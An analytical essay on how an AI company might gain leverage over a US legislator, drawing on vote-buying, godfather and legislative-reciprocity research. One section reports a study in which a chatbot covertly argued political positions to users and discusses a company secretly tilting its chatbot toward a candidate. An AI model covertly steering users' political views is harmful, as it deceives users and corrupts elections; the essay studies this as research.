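Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a candidate a minimum level of AI capability that doesn't depend on the company's permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to a US campaign that wants to avoid having to defend its use of Chinese software.

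Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that gave one candidate an unreleased model could therefore give her a longer lead than any of these gaps.

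House members face election every two years, so whatever gave the member an edge last time will be free to download by the next campaign. The company can then offer her a newer model, but a lead in general ability seems to add few votes. In the 2025 British experiments, a model trained with ten times the computing power was only about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. Even if that whole difference turned into votes, it would add about 42 among the 2,650 voters in the table, before any of the effect wore off.

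Training a model specifically to persuade can matter more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so a company with a secret training method could have a real advantage until others learned the method. The method that improved Llama has already been published.

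Closed models also compete with one another. In the petition experiments, models from several leading companies produced broadly similar results. If one supplier refuses to serve a candidate, she can try another, unless every company's rules prohibit campaigns like hers from using its models. Because the alternatives are so similar, she will give up almost nothing to keep the first supplier.

### Control of a chatbot that voters already use

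An operator with millions of users has a place in conversations that voters were going to have anyway, which no campaign can buy from a rival. The operator could have its chatbot favour one candidate, or an insider could do so without permission. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well such steering works.

The researchers built a chatbot, recruited registered voters in three US states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for eight weeks. One version argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The researchers chose basic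 income because few people hold firm views on it and it comes up easily in talk about jobs and money.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. When opinions were treated as votes on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. Forty percent of the people with the steered chatbot never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. People who had more conversations in which it mentioned basic income were no more persuaded than the rest.

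Elections offer even fewer opportunities for influence. In a week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. Users of the steered chatbot also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would be easier to catch, because outsiders can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and compare the answers.

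Still, if a third of the 300,000 voters in the invented case used the company's chatbot and 1 percent of them switched, the result would shift by 2,000 votes, more than three times the member's winning margin. The 1 percent estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election. They also note that a determined company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it, which might work better. Control of a popular chatbot is thus the hardest of these advantages to replace, but a company would struggle to use it without losing customers.

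### Who can prove what decided the race

Suppose the company tilted its chatbot and the member won by 600 votes. To show that she owes it her seat, the company would have to detect a change of 0.1 percentage points, or 300 switches among 300,000 voters. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their main comparison and could not distinguish a 1-point effect from zero. At the same precision per person, detecting 0.1 points would take about 1.9 million participants, more than six times the number who voted.

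A campaign can get better evidence about a tool it uses itself, because it can leave out some voters at random and compare the two groups, as in the field experiments. But it gives up votes among the people it leaves out, and the result is an average with a margin of error, which rarely settles whether the tool decided a close election. Without such a test, informed people can disagree enormously. The 12 experts' estimates of how much of a survey effect persists in the real world ranged from 1 to 60 percent. Applied to the 133 switches in the table, that range gives about 1 to 80 votes.

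This uncertainty weakens the company's claim to a favour, though perhaps not immediately. Chen and colleagues used the lowest estimate partly because experts tend to overestimate the effects of persuasion, and a candidate who has just won may do the same. But when the company asks for something that will hurt her, she has good reason to reconsider how much it helped, and her campaign manager will readily offer another explanation for the win. If the company helped by secretly biasing a chatbot, it cannot claim the debt without telling her what it did, which would give her information that could ruin the company.

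## Field studies of clientelism and of sponsors who put politicians in office

A party that gives a voter food before an election faces a simpler version of the company's problem. The voter already has the food when he votes, and if nobody can see his ballot, he can choose whomever he likes. Parties in many countries hand out food anyway, so they presumably get something for it. Some researchers think parties find ways to watch voters and punish those who cheat. Others think voters feel obliged to give something back.

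### Watching and punishing voters in Argentina

In *Perverse Accountability*, Stokes (2005) argues that political machines can monitor how people vote. These are parties that trade small benefits for votes through networks of neighbourhood workers, and her main example is Argentina's Peronist party. When she did her research, Argentine parties printed their own ballots, each listing only that party's candidates. A Peronist organiser explained that workers gave voters the ballot in the taxi to the polling station and put them straight into the queue, which left little chance to swap it. The workers also lived among their voters, and one said you could tell that a neighbour had voted against your party if he couldn't look you in the eye on election day.

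Organisers punish people who take favours and then seem to vote for another party by excluding them from later handouts. When Stokes's team asked one organiser what she did about such a man, she answered, "He's dead. He died, forever."

Stokes models this as a repeated game, and her result is close to the repayment condition for politicians. Let b be the value to the voter of the reward he gets at each election, and d how much he minds voting for the machine instead of the party he prefers. Let p be the chance that the machine notices if he cheats, and δ the weight he gives to the next election compared with this one. If he keeps the bargain, he gets b − d every time. If he cheats once, he saves d, but with chance p he loses all later rewards. He does at least as well by keeping the bargain when

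d ≤ b × pδ / (1 − δ + pδ)

If the machine always notices, p is 1 and the limit is δb, which has the same form as the politician's limit of δn. If it never notices, it can buy only voters who don't mind voting for it. Between these extremes the limit falls more slowly than p, because a single detection ends a long run of rewards. With δ at 0.8, the limit is 0.8b when the machine always notices, 0.67b when it notices half the time, and 0.29b when it notices one time in ten.

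If a clause is removed in committee and a company has only a one in ten chance of learning who was responsible, the company still keeps about a third of the influence over a politician that it would have with full information. Secrecy therefore protects her less than one might expect. But the calculation assumes that the company will permanently cut her off if it catches her, and that is harder to do to a member whose vote it needs next month than to one voter among thousands.

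Stokes tested the model with a survey of 1,920 voters in December 2001 and January 2002. Among 734 low-income respondents, 89 said they had received goods from a party, mostly food. She estimated that a poor Peronist supporter who got her ballot from a party worker had a 13 percent chance of having received goods and let them influence her vote, compared with 7 percent for a similar voter who picked up her ballot in the booth. The margins of error are wide (7 to 22 percent and 4 to 12 percent), and people who accept a ballot from a party worker may already be friendlier to the party. Only about one in five of the poor recipients said the goods had influenced them, although some may have been embarrassed to admit it.

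The model also predicts that a machine will give nothing to its firmest supporters, who would vote for it anyway and can't credibly threaten to stop. The survey partly supports this. Only 10 percent of people who received goods rated the Peronists "very good", against 31 percent of those who received nothing. But nearly 60 percent of recipients rated the party "good", while the model predicts that a machine will spend on people who are indifferent or mildly opposed. By the same logic, an AI company would do best to help politicians who lean slightly against it.

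### Finding people who feel obliged

Finan and Schechter argue that vote-buying in Paraguay works partly because recipients want to repay a kindness. To test this, they used a measure of that feeling from outside politics, a trust game that 187 people from rural villages had played for real money in 2002. The first player received 8,000 guaraníes, about $1.60, and could send some of it to an anonymous partner. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the partner could return any amount. Before learning how much the first player had sent, the partner had to say what he would return for each possible amount.

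Finan and Schechter measured reciprocity as the average share a player returned when the sender gave half his money or more, minus the share he returned when the sender gave only a quarter. The subtraction separates the response to good treatment from general generosity, since a generous person returns a lot whatever he receives. The players interacted only once and anonymously, so they had nothing further to gain by repaying, and the measure captures intrinsic reciprocity.

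A household survey between March and July 2007 included 140 of the same people. Respondents were asked whether any party had offered them money, food, medicine or help with bills before the municipal elections of November 2006. About a quarter of the full survey sample said yes. The average offer was worth $48, when a day's farm work paid $3 or $4. People who scored one standard deviation higher on reciprocity in the 2002 game were about 44 percent more likely to have received an offer. Without adjusting for age, wealth, party and other characteristics, the difference was 9.6 percentage points.

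The parties worked through middlemen, and in 2010 the researchers interviewed 38 of the 43 who were active in ten of the villages. On average, these men and women had lived in their village for 39 years and done the job for 18. They could name the spouses of 84 percent of the villagers they were asked about. They knew less about the villagers' character. For two thirds of villagers, they correctly guessed whether the person would give away at least half the money in a sharing game, but their guesses of the exact amounts were only weakly related to what people gave.

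Fear of being watched does not seem to explain the pattern. The middlemen thought that 93 percent of villagers believed their votes were secret, and they were no more likely to approach those who doubted it. The study provides clearer evidence of whom middlemen choose than of what the gifts achieve. More reciprocal recipients voted more often for the party that had paid them, but this result rests on 22 people. Finan and Schechter also accept that parties may have been paying known supporters to turn out, or choosing people who would make a long-running bargain easier to keep.

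Lawson and Greene (2014), in *Making clientelism work*, likewise argue that norms of reciprocity make voters in Mexico more likely to comply. *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* reports a survey experiment, also in Mexico, in which receiving goods from a candidate made voters less confident that their ballot was secret. Voters may reason that a party would not waste food on people it cannot monitor. The same gift could therefore make some voters grateful and others worried, which complicates the contrast between obligation and fear.

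It could also cause anger. *When Clientelism Backfires* presents evidence from Argentina and the rest of Latin America that voters who care strongly about democratic norms tend to punish parties that try to buy their votes, either by voting for someone else or by spoiling their ballots. A politician who prides herself on her independence might react similarly to a supplier who reminds her of what she owes.

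The Paraguayan middlemen picked out people who were already inclined to be grateful. An AI company could in principle choose its candidates the same way, which would raise g, the pull of gratitude in the repayment condition. It would have months to judge a newcomer instead of the middlemen's 39 years. But software that drafts a candidate's messages processes a detailed record of how she treats volunteers and donors once she no longer needs them. Whether the company may look at that record depends on its contract with the campaign.

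### Brokers who can take their voters elsewhere

Politicians owe something to brokers who deliver votes, whereas voters who accept food owe something to the politician, so a broker's position is closer to the AI company's. Novaes (2018), in *Disloyal Brokers and Weak Parties*, studied brokers in Brazil, most of whom are candidates for mayor. Such a candidate has followers in his town who are loyal to him rather than to a party, and he asks them to vote for a party's candidates for Congress. In return, the party gives him money, state resources or a nomination.

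Novaes's earlier dissertation, *Modular Parties* (2015), traces most of a broker's bargaining power to his ability to deliver the same votes to any party. A party that refuses his terms loses his voters, and a competitor may gain them. In the worked example, the company's threat to move to the member's opponent doubled n in the same way.

Novaes counts a broker as disloyal if he changes party. Party membership is public, but a simple comparison would mislead because brokers have good reason to leave parties that are already failing. He used a court decision that unexpectedly penalised switching by local politicians who had won office, while those who had lost remained free to leave. He compared narrow winners with narrow losers, before and after the decision. Novaes found that winners became more dependable than losers only once the decision was in force. In his *Author Summary* (2017), he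 concludes that when mayoral candidates switch, their old parties receive fewer votes for their deputies (members of Congress).

The measure is a little crude, since it counts a broker as loyal if he stays in the party but does nothing for it, and as disloyal if he leaves after delivering every vote he promised. Still, it shows that parties could rely little on a promise to stay until brokers had a lot to lose by leaving.

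These brokers can collect what they are owed before the election, so they don't depend on anyone remembering a debt for long. Their hold on the party comes from the votes they will control at the next election. *Political Clientelism in Mexico* (Hagene, 2014) describes a village inside Mexico City where a politician who acted as patron to a network of brokers changed parties a few months before the 2012 elections. The brokers split over whether to go with him, and most voters followed their own broker without being forced. The network helped residents solve problems with the authorities, and the brokers hoped for public jobs in return.

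An AI company can change sides as freely as a broker can, but there is little sign that voters would follow it as they follow a broker. Its chatbot may help millions of people with their problems, but when researchers had a chatbot quietly argue for a policy for eight weeks, opinions barely changed.

Parties sometimes have more power than their brokers. Where a town has two brokers, a party can threaten to hire the other one, and a party in government can ration what it hands out. In *Why Do Clientelist Brokers Go Rogue?*, Langston and Castro Cornejo argue that brokers with a fixed territory in Mexico have strong reasons to build long-term relationships in which they depend on their patrons. They dispute the usual view that brokers are naturally disloyal. A company that earns most of its income from one governing party's campaigns and contracts might become similarly dependent on that party.

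### The governor and the godfather

Nigerians call a sponsor who puts politicians into office a godfather. Hoffmann (2010), in *Fairy godfathers and magical elections*, defines godfatherism as a system in which certain people can decide a party's nominations and make sure their nominees win, mainly to serve private interests. Her case is Anambra, a state in south-eastern Nigeria, where the governor had quarrelled with his godfather. In 2003 he was the only governor from the ruling People's Democratic Party who was not automatically renominated.

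Chris Uba, a rich young businessman who financed the party in the region, chose Chris Ngige as the replacement. Ngige was a little-known doctor who had been hoping for a seat in the Senate. Uba paid for the campaign and, according to Hoffmann, organised the rigging of the election across the state.

Unlike the company in the invented case, Uba got the favour in writing. He later gave a copy of the agreement to Human Rights Watch's investigators for *Case Study B*, to show that Ngige had broken it. Ngige had promised "absolute loyalty to the person of Chief Chris Uba" and agreed to let him control all important appointments and all government contracts. The document called Ngige, the future governor, the "Administrator" and Uba the "Leader/Financier". If mediation failed after a breach, Uba could take revenge however he saw fit.

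Ngige told Human Rights Watch that he tried to break away from Uba immediately after the election. He said that Uba kept demanding money from the state treasury, and that armed men had forced Ngige, shortly before his inauguration, to sign a pledge of 3 billion naira (then about $23 million), roughly three times what the state received from the federal government each month. Uba denied ever asking for cash. Daily Trust's *What does Chris Uba want?* blames the break on Ngige's refusal to let Uba go on taking a regular share of the budget, wording that suggests Uba may have received some money first.

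On July 10, 2003, less than two months after the inauguration, armed policemen seized the governor, Ngige, and made him sign a letter of resignation at gunpoint. The state legislature eagerly accepted it. While the police were still holding him in a hotel, Ngige accused his deputy of ambition (Igboanugo, 2003, *Ngige accuses deputy of being ambitious*). A federal court threw out the resignation, and Ngige stayed in office.

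A US diplomatic cable from January 2004, published in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2004), describes how the president of the Nigerian Senate tried to arrange a truce. The truce did not last, and later that year armed gangs burned part of the governor's headquarters while policemen watched. As many as 24 people died in the clashes and looting that followed. Ngige blamed Uba for both the kidnapping and the attack, and Uba denied it.

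In March 2006 a federal appeal court ruled that Ngige's 2003 victory had been fraudulent. Peter Obi, his opponent from another party, became governor.

Ngige resisted Uba for almost three years, then lost the office Uba had obtained for him. Uba lost control of the governorship to a rival party. His influence had declined by 2007, which Human Rights Watch attributes largely to his brother Andy, who took over the state party to run for governor himself. Nobody punished Chris Uba, and according to Daily Trust, he was trying to decide who could stand as the party's candidate before the 2010 election.

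### What the sponsor's hold rested on

Gratitude did little for Uba, and neither did the signed oath with its revenge clause, which he would hardly have needed if he had expected to rely on gratitude. He also asked for so much that c, in the repayment condition, was far above anything that gratitude or help at the next election could offset. A godfather who wanted only a road contract and a job for his nephew might have got both without trouble, and few people outside Anambra would have heard of him. In most famous cases the bargain broke down, so these cases probably make sponsors look less successful than they are.

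Uba got much further by using force, but the force was not really his own, because Nigeria's police answer to the federal government. Ngige said the kidnapping showed why even a governor could not turn to them for help. Asked about Uba in an interview, President Olusegun Obasanjo called him the "young man who helped the PDP to win" in Anambra, and the party kept Uba on its national board of trustees throughout. The American cable includes accusations that Obasanjo himself might be the main person stirring up trouble for the governor. This does not prove that the president ordered anything, but it fits the behaviour of the police, who apparently saw no risk in helping Uba and some risk in stopping him.

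Protection from higher up therefore looks like the best explanation of how Uba could keep attacking a sitting governor. It also explains why he failed in the federal courts, which did not share the government's indulgence towards him and reversed both the forced resignation and the election.

Uba had another hold over Ngige because he had helped him by rigging the election. A rigged victory, unlike an honest one, can be overturned after the winner takes office, and the man who rigged it knows where the evidence is. In December 2004, after both men had long insisted that the election was lawful, Uba spoke publicly about how Ngige had really won, as Edike (2004) reported in *How Anambra Governorship Poll Was Rigged*. Obi had collected his own evidence of fraud, so Uba's remarks may not have affected the ruling fifteen months later. In any case, exposing the fraud was of little use to someone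 who wanted a share of the state's money, because it could only put somebody else in office.

### What an AI supplier could copy

A party worker in Stokes's study had ten bags of food for about forty voters. She could do without any one of those voters, and they were poor enough for a bag of food to matter. An AI company that needs a particular committee member can't do without her. She is unlikely to need food, but she may badly need votes. By Stokes's account, a good reward is worth a lot to the person who receives it and costs the giver little. Software fits this description rather well, since one more licence costs an AI company very little. It is a weaker reward in that the member can get something similar elsewhere, which a hungry voter in a town with one active party machine often cannot.

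Voters also judge whether a supplier will still be around after an election. In a poor neighbourhood of Lima before Peru's 1985 election, Stokes watched a political party from elsewhere open a soup kitchen. Residents correctly predicted that it would close after the vote, and they ignored the party's appeal for support. A company that first offers free tools two months before an election should expect a similar reception. A company that has provided reliable support for six years has more help that it could threaten to withdraw.

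The larger difference is that an elected official can command parts of the state. Ngige controlled a budget and appointments, though not the police, and that was enough to hold out against a sponsor who used far rougher methods than any software firm is likely to. A first-term member of the US House controls much less, but a company cannot remove her mid-term. If she refuses a request, the company has to wait up to two years for the next election.

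In a democracy with working courts, an AI company could have a milder form of the help that Uba apparently got from the police. If the company is close to a president or to party leaders, they might deny an uncooperative legislator a good committee seat or money for her next campaign. The company could therefore have leverage even over legislators it never helped, but only as long as those leaders kept their positions and wanted to please it.

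A supplier to whom many politicians owe favours can also use them to pressure one who refuses to repay. One Anambra legislator said that most of his colleagues in 2003 were "in bondage" to Uba much as Ngige was, which helps explain why they accepted the resignation so readily. A company that had helped thirty members of Congress could ask the other twenty-nine to pressure the member in the invented case.

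Each of them is also a potential witness, though. In 2006 PDP leaders in Anambra promised state legislators guaranteed nomination at the next election if they impeached Obi. The legislators impeached him, and a court later put him back in office. The party then failed to deliver the nominations, and legislators who felt cheated described the arrangement to Human Rights Watch.

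## Tests of whether politicians repay past help

Uba and Ngige fell out so violently that their case is a poor guide to ordinary gratitude. Much more commonly, a legislator takes help from a donor and later does him a small service. These cases are harder to study because the legislator may just want the donor's help in the next election. To isolate gratitude (g in the repayment condition), researchers need politicians who expect nothing more from whoever helped them. Some have studied legislators who are about to leave politics, and others have designed games in which the helper has nothing more to offer.

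### Legislators on their way out

Fong first asked legislators what they expect of one another. In August and September 2018, 134 state legislators and 134 legislative staffers read about a fictional Senator Armstrong, who would soon leave the legislature. Armstrong was deciding whether to vote for an amendment that would spend money in the district of a colleague, Senator Baker. Fong randomly varied whether the state had a budget surplus or a deficit and whether Baker had recently voted for one of Armstrong's bills.

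Respondents rated Armstrong's likely vote on a seven-point scale. The average rating was between "somewhat unlikely" and neutral if Baker had not helped in the past, and about "somewhat likely" if Baker had. The past favour affected the ratings roughly twice as much as the budget did, although the budget is a far better reason to vote for or against spending.

Only about 2 percent of those invited took part, and they may have been unusually kind. But they were describing colleagues, not themselves, so they were less likely to be trying to look good. It also means legislators count on this behaviour in others, which gives them a reason to do favours even for colleagues who will soon leave.

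Fong examined real votes from the lame duck session, the two months between a US election and the arrival of the new Congress, when members who have lost their seats can still vote. Fong followed 59 members who lost a primary or general election between 2012 and 2018 and then left politics. Some had received millions of dollars' worth of support from the super PAC associated with their party's leader in their chamber, while others had received little or nothing. If legislators repay help only to secure more of it, that difference should no longer affect their votes after a defeat.

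Fong scored each vote as 1 if the member voted with most of her party, −1 if she voted against it, and 0 if she abstained or was absent. Fong then compared scores in the first year of each Congress, before the super PACs had spent anything on these races, with scores in the lame duck session, adjusting for how party colleagues who had kept their seats voted on the same questions. After a member's defeat, her score fell by 0.180 if she had received an average amount of help, and the fall was 0.053 smaller for each additional standard deviation of help.

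Suppose a member had voted with her party 90 times out of 100 and against it 10 times, for a score of 0.80. Her score would fall by 0.180 if she switched sides on nine of the 90 votes she had cast with the party, or skipped 18 of them. One standard deviation of extra help would reverse two or three of the nine switches, or about five of the 18 absences. Gratitude for that much help therefore made up for less than a third of the loyalty that an average member lost with her seat. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 59 people, and the true effect of that extra help on the score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.08.

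The leaders' money had not saved any of these seats, yet the members who received more of it stayed more loyal. So a politician who knows that a supplier tried to help her may feel she owes it something, even if the supplier cannot prove its help decided the race.

The gap may reflect resentment as well as gratitude, since members who received little may have been angry with a leader who had left them to lose. Fong expects legislators to repay bad treatment too. A supplier that helps forty candidates but refuses another who asked may therefore gain mild goodwill from the forty and determined opposition from the one it refused.

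Some members may also have been hoping for a job. Fong removed anyone who later ran for Congress or appeared in a database of people who move between government and lobbying or related work. The remaining members might still include some who wanted such a job but failed to get one. A member on good terms with her leader might have had both more campaign money and higher hopes of a job.

The largest difference from the invented case is what the leaders got in return. A departing member can easily vote with her own party, and she probably agrees with most of what it proposes. Striking a testing requirement she thinks is sensible would be harder for her, even if she never had to face voters again.

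### A favour from a particular person

In Fong's third study, the help was a seat on one of the most powerful committees of the House of Representatives. These seats are scarce, and party leaders have a lot of influence over who gets them but find it much harder to take one back. If a member had obeyed the leader out of fear, she might therefore become less obedient after receiving a seat.

Fong matched each of 324 House members who received such seats between 1973 and 2020 with a colleague who had none. The colleague was from the same party, had served equally long, and had voted with the party about as often in the previous Congress. The two groups' average scores beforehand were 0.742 and 0.743. After the appointments, the new committee members scored 0.015 higher than their matched colleagues, a difference of less than one switched vote in a hundred.

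The gain disappeared when the leader who had made the appointment left office, with an estimated change of −0.033, more than enough to cancel it. Committee work does not explain why the members had become more loyal, because they still sat on the same committees, with the same colleagues and the same chances to learn and to trade votes. A change in the agenda under the new leader does not explain the drop either, because the pattern also held in the minority party, whose leader has little control over the agenda. Fong concludes that legislators feel gratitude towards the particular person who did them the favour.

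The evidence for this is thin because only three leaders in the period left in the middle of a Congress (Gerald Ford, Jim Wright and John Boehner), and the votes after their departures make up 2.7 percent of the data. A member who had supported a leader only in the hope of future favours might also behave this way, since she would have no reason to keep pleasing him once he left. The study is therefore better evidence of whom legislators repay than of why they do it.

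Fong also describes Lamar Alexander, a moderate Republican senator who seems to have repaid a friend. Alexander announced in December 2018 that he would not run again, and many people expected him to break with his party on important votes. Instead he cast the deciding vote against calling witnesses at President Trump's impeachment trial, which news reports attributed to his long friendship with Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader. In November 2020 he said that he opposed Judy Shelton's nomination to the Federal Reserve Board but would be out of town for the vote. His absence would have let McConnell confirm her, but two other Republicans had to quarantine.

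Alexander may have had his own reasons for both decisions. Still, being out of town is an attractive way to repay a friend, because he could let the friend have the result without changing his own stated opinion. Similarly, a member who owes a company a favour might be more willing to miss a committee meeting than to propose the company's amendment.

### Votes after the donors stop giving

*Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes?* (Bronars and Lott, 1997) comes closer to the case of an outside supplier than evidence about party leaders, who see their members nearly every day. It used 661 House members who served at least two terms between 1977 and 1990, 91 of whom retired. Staff at 20 PACs confirmed in interviews that PACs almost never give to a member who has announced her retirement. Total PAC contributions to the average retiring member fell by about $74,000 (in 1982 dollars)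 in her last term, while the average House member received about $15,000 more from one term to the next.

Bronars and Lott reasoned that if contributions buy votes, a retiring member should move away from her donors' positions once the money stops. If donors simply give to politicians who already agree with them, her voting should not change.

Retiring members mostly voted as they had before. Bronars and Lott used ratings from interest groups, which score legislators from 0 to 100 by how often they vote the way the group wants. Among retiring members whose contributions from labour unions fell by more than half, the rating from the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, rose by 0.14 points. The margin of error is about plus or minus 5 points, so this comparison alone could easily miss an effect as small as the one Fong later found. But Bronars and Lott also ran regressions that adjusted for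 years of service, state and period. In 11 of 15 cases, retiring members who lost more of a group's money voted slightly more as the group wanted, though usually by no more than chance could explain.

They found two exceptions. Retiring members who lost money from a pro-defence group voted with that group less often, by about 1.4 points for every $1,000 lost. And members who got an unusually large share of their PAC money from conservative committees became less conservative when that money stopped. The second exception is based on only 8 of the 661 members, but it raises the possibility that a donor matters more to a politician who has few others.

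Bronars and Lott conclude that donors support politicians who already share their views. Their test is good evidence against hope and fear as the main reasons for these votes, because both should weaken when a member decides to leave. It is much weaker evidence against gratitude, because it detects changes in voting, and a member who felt she owed the unions something would keep voting with them in her last term, just as a member who agreed with them would.

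These members also announced their retirement about a year before the election, on average, and earlier survey evidence suggests they had privately decided about eight months before that. Some votes in the "last term" therefore came from members who still expected to run again, and others came from members who expected to become lobbyists. Bronars and Lott allowed for both possibilities and still found little sign of vote-buying, although their information on later careers covered only 27 retiring members, all of whom left in January 1979.

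Fong found a clear fall in party loyalty when members had no future in Congress. This does not necessarily contradict Bronars and Lott's results, because the two studies measured different things. Losing an election may change a member's feelings about her party in a way that choosing to retire does not. Fong's score also falls when a member skips a vote, while most of the interest-group ratings do not count absences. Bronars and Lott cite earlier work by Lott showing that politicians in their last term vote less often but do not change how they vote. If the members in Fong's study did the same, the leaders' money partly bought attendance in December.

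The result may also not extend to AI companies, because the legal limit of $10,000 made each PAC one small donor among many. A supplier that ran most of a campaign's software, or whose super PAC spent several million dollars on one race, would be far more important to the candidate than any donor Bronars and Lott studied.

### Gratitude when the next voters are watching

Most politicians who owe favours are not about to leave office, so they have to weigh repaying those favours against their chances of re-election. Dalmia, Drazen and Ozbay (2020) studied this trade-off experimentally in *Reciprocity versus Reelection*. They recruited 300 students at the University of Maryland and put them in groups of one candidate and two voters.

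The first voter could pay to elect the candidate, who then divided $15 between the two voters. The second voter could pay to re-elect her, and if he did, she divided another $10 between them. She kept none of this money, but the experimenters paid her a dollar for every dollar she gave to one of the two voters. The voters did not know which of them it was.

Showing gratitude to the first voter cost some candidates money. They earned money by giving to the second voter, so each dollar they gave the first was a dollar they did not earn, and the first voter could do nothing more for them. In some sessions the second voter could see how the candidate had divided the $15 before he decided whether to re-elect her. He might take a large gift to the first voter as a sign that her interests lay with that voter, and might refuse to pay for her re-election. These candidates gave the first voter the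 following average amounts out of the $15.

| What it cost to vote | Second voter could not see the gift | Second voter could see the gift |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2.59 | $3.50 |
| $6 | $4.93 | $2.82 |

When voting cost $6, the wish for re-election cut the gift by about 43 percent but did not eliminate it. When voting cost $1, the second voter was easier to persuade, and watched candidates gave no less than the others. The difference between $2.59 and $3.50 could be due to chance.

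In the invented case, the company is like the first voter, and the people who will vote in the member's next election are like the second. If she can strike the testing requirement in a clause that nobody outside the committee will read, her case belongs in the left-hand column. If a newspaper has written about it, her case belongs in the right-hand column, and how much she can safely repay the company depends on how easily her voters would abandon her.

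Some of the money may not have been gratitude. In the second division, after the second voter had re-elected them, these candidates still gave the first voter 13 to 20 percent of the $10 in the sessions where gifts were hidden, compared with 17 to 33 percent of the $15 in the first division. Dalmia and colleagues treat the later gifts as plain generosity, but some could also be further repayment for the first voter's help, and the two can't be distinguished in this experiment.

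The left-hand column also suggests that people repay more when the help was costly to the helper. Every voter started the round with $6, so a voter who paid $6 to elect the candidate had nothing left, and the candidate may have felt sorry for him as well as grateful. Either way, a politician who knows how little an extra licence costs a software company may not feel that she owes the company much for one.

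Candidates who earned money by giving to the *first* voter had a reason to pretend to be loyal to the second. When gifts were visible, at least four in five of those who won re-election had given the second voter a third or more of the $15, but 55 percent gave him nothing once he had re-elected them. When gifts were hidden, pretending was pointless, and a smaller share of re-elected candidates gave him nothing (21 or 34 percent, depending on the cost of voting). Like the second voter, a supplier may mistake a politician who has another election to win for a loyal friend.

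Results from students may not apply to politicians, because politics might attract people who feel less obliged to repay favours, or weaken that sense of obligation. One experiment suggests the opposite. Dalmia and colleagues cite work by Enemark and colleagues (2016), in which Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an earlier election played games that measure reciprocity. This close-election design treats the result of a very tight race as nearly random, so the two groups should be alike except that one went on to hold office. The winners were more reciprocal. Holding office apparently taught them to return favours, perhaps because so much political work consists of exchanging them. If the same is true in Washington, g may be higher for a member in her tenth year than for one in her first.

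Politicians' behaviour in games for small sums may still be a poor guide to how they make laws. *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, by Armand, Coutts and colleagues, compared behaviour in one such game with real conduct in northern Mozambique. Citizens could send bribes to real local leaders, who could return the favour. The citizens sent bribes to leaders whom the researchers had separately observed taking community money, and those leaders were likely to reciprocate. So behaviour in a game can match behaviour outside it, at least for bribery among people who know each other's reputations. None of these games involved a politician who had been helped by a company or an AI system.

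### Getting a meeting

An easier way to repay a supporter is to meet them. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman used a randomised experiment to test whether congressional offices do this for donors. A political organisation asked 191 offices for meetings with some of its members who lived in the district. All of these people had donated to political campaigns, but the organisation revealed this only to randomly chosen offices. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often when their office knew the visitors were donors.

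Prior agreement cannot explain the difference, because chance decided which offices knew the visitors were donors. Every office received a request from the same organisation on behalf of the same kind of people. This is therefore the cleanest evidence that money changes how politicians treat someone. The gap is also large. If the rate at least tripled, senior people were available to at most a third of the visitors they thought were ordinary constituents.

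But the experiment measured only access, and nobody recorded whether the offices did anything differently after the meetings. A legislator can listen to someone and still vote as she had planned. The offices' motives are also unclear. Past donors are likely to give again, so a chief of staff who agrees to meet one may be thinking of future fundraising rather than feeling indebted.

A meeting may still be worth a lot to a company. The rules for testing AI models are technical, and a first-term member may hear about their costs only from the firms that would have to pay them. If the company persuades her, it has influenced her without calling in a favour, and she may even be right to change her mind. But groups with less money to give, such as the researchers who proposed the tests, may have found it harder to get a meeting.

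### What a company could collect

These studies put g above zero, but none of them measures it in percentage points of the chance of re-election, the unit used in the worked example. They suggest that it is small compared with the other things a legislator considers, since it changed only a few votes in a hundred in Fong's data. Those figures are averages over all kinds of votes, including many whose outcome was never in doubt, so the effect could be larger on a vote that the leader cared about a lot. It could also be larger for actions that nobody records. Fong, like Bronars and Lott, had to rely on public votes, whereas the company in the invented case wants something done in committee.

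A small g matters most to a supplier with close competitors. In the worked example, an equally good rival tool reduced the politician's limit to zero. If she is grateful enough to accept a loss of half a point, her limit is instead 0.5, which might cover an absence or a helpful phone call to a regulator. When competitors can match a company's campaign software within months, gratitude of this size may be most of the influence the company has left.

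It is less clear how long the feeling lasts. The defeated members voted within weeks of the spending on their behalf. The committee study followed members for less than two years, to the end of the Congress in which they received their seats. According to Fong, nobody has established whether an obligation ends once a legislator has returned the favour, whether it fades or grows with time, or whether she can owe it to a group. Leverage that lasts through several requests depends on all three answers. But Fong points out that leaders such as Tip O'Neill and Harry Reid announced their retirement long in advance and still led effectively to the end, which would be odd if their colleagues had cared only about future rewards.

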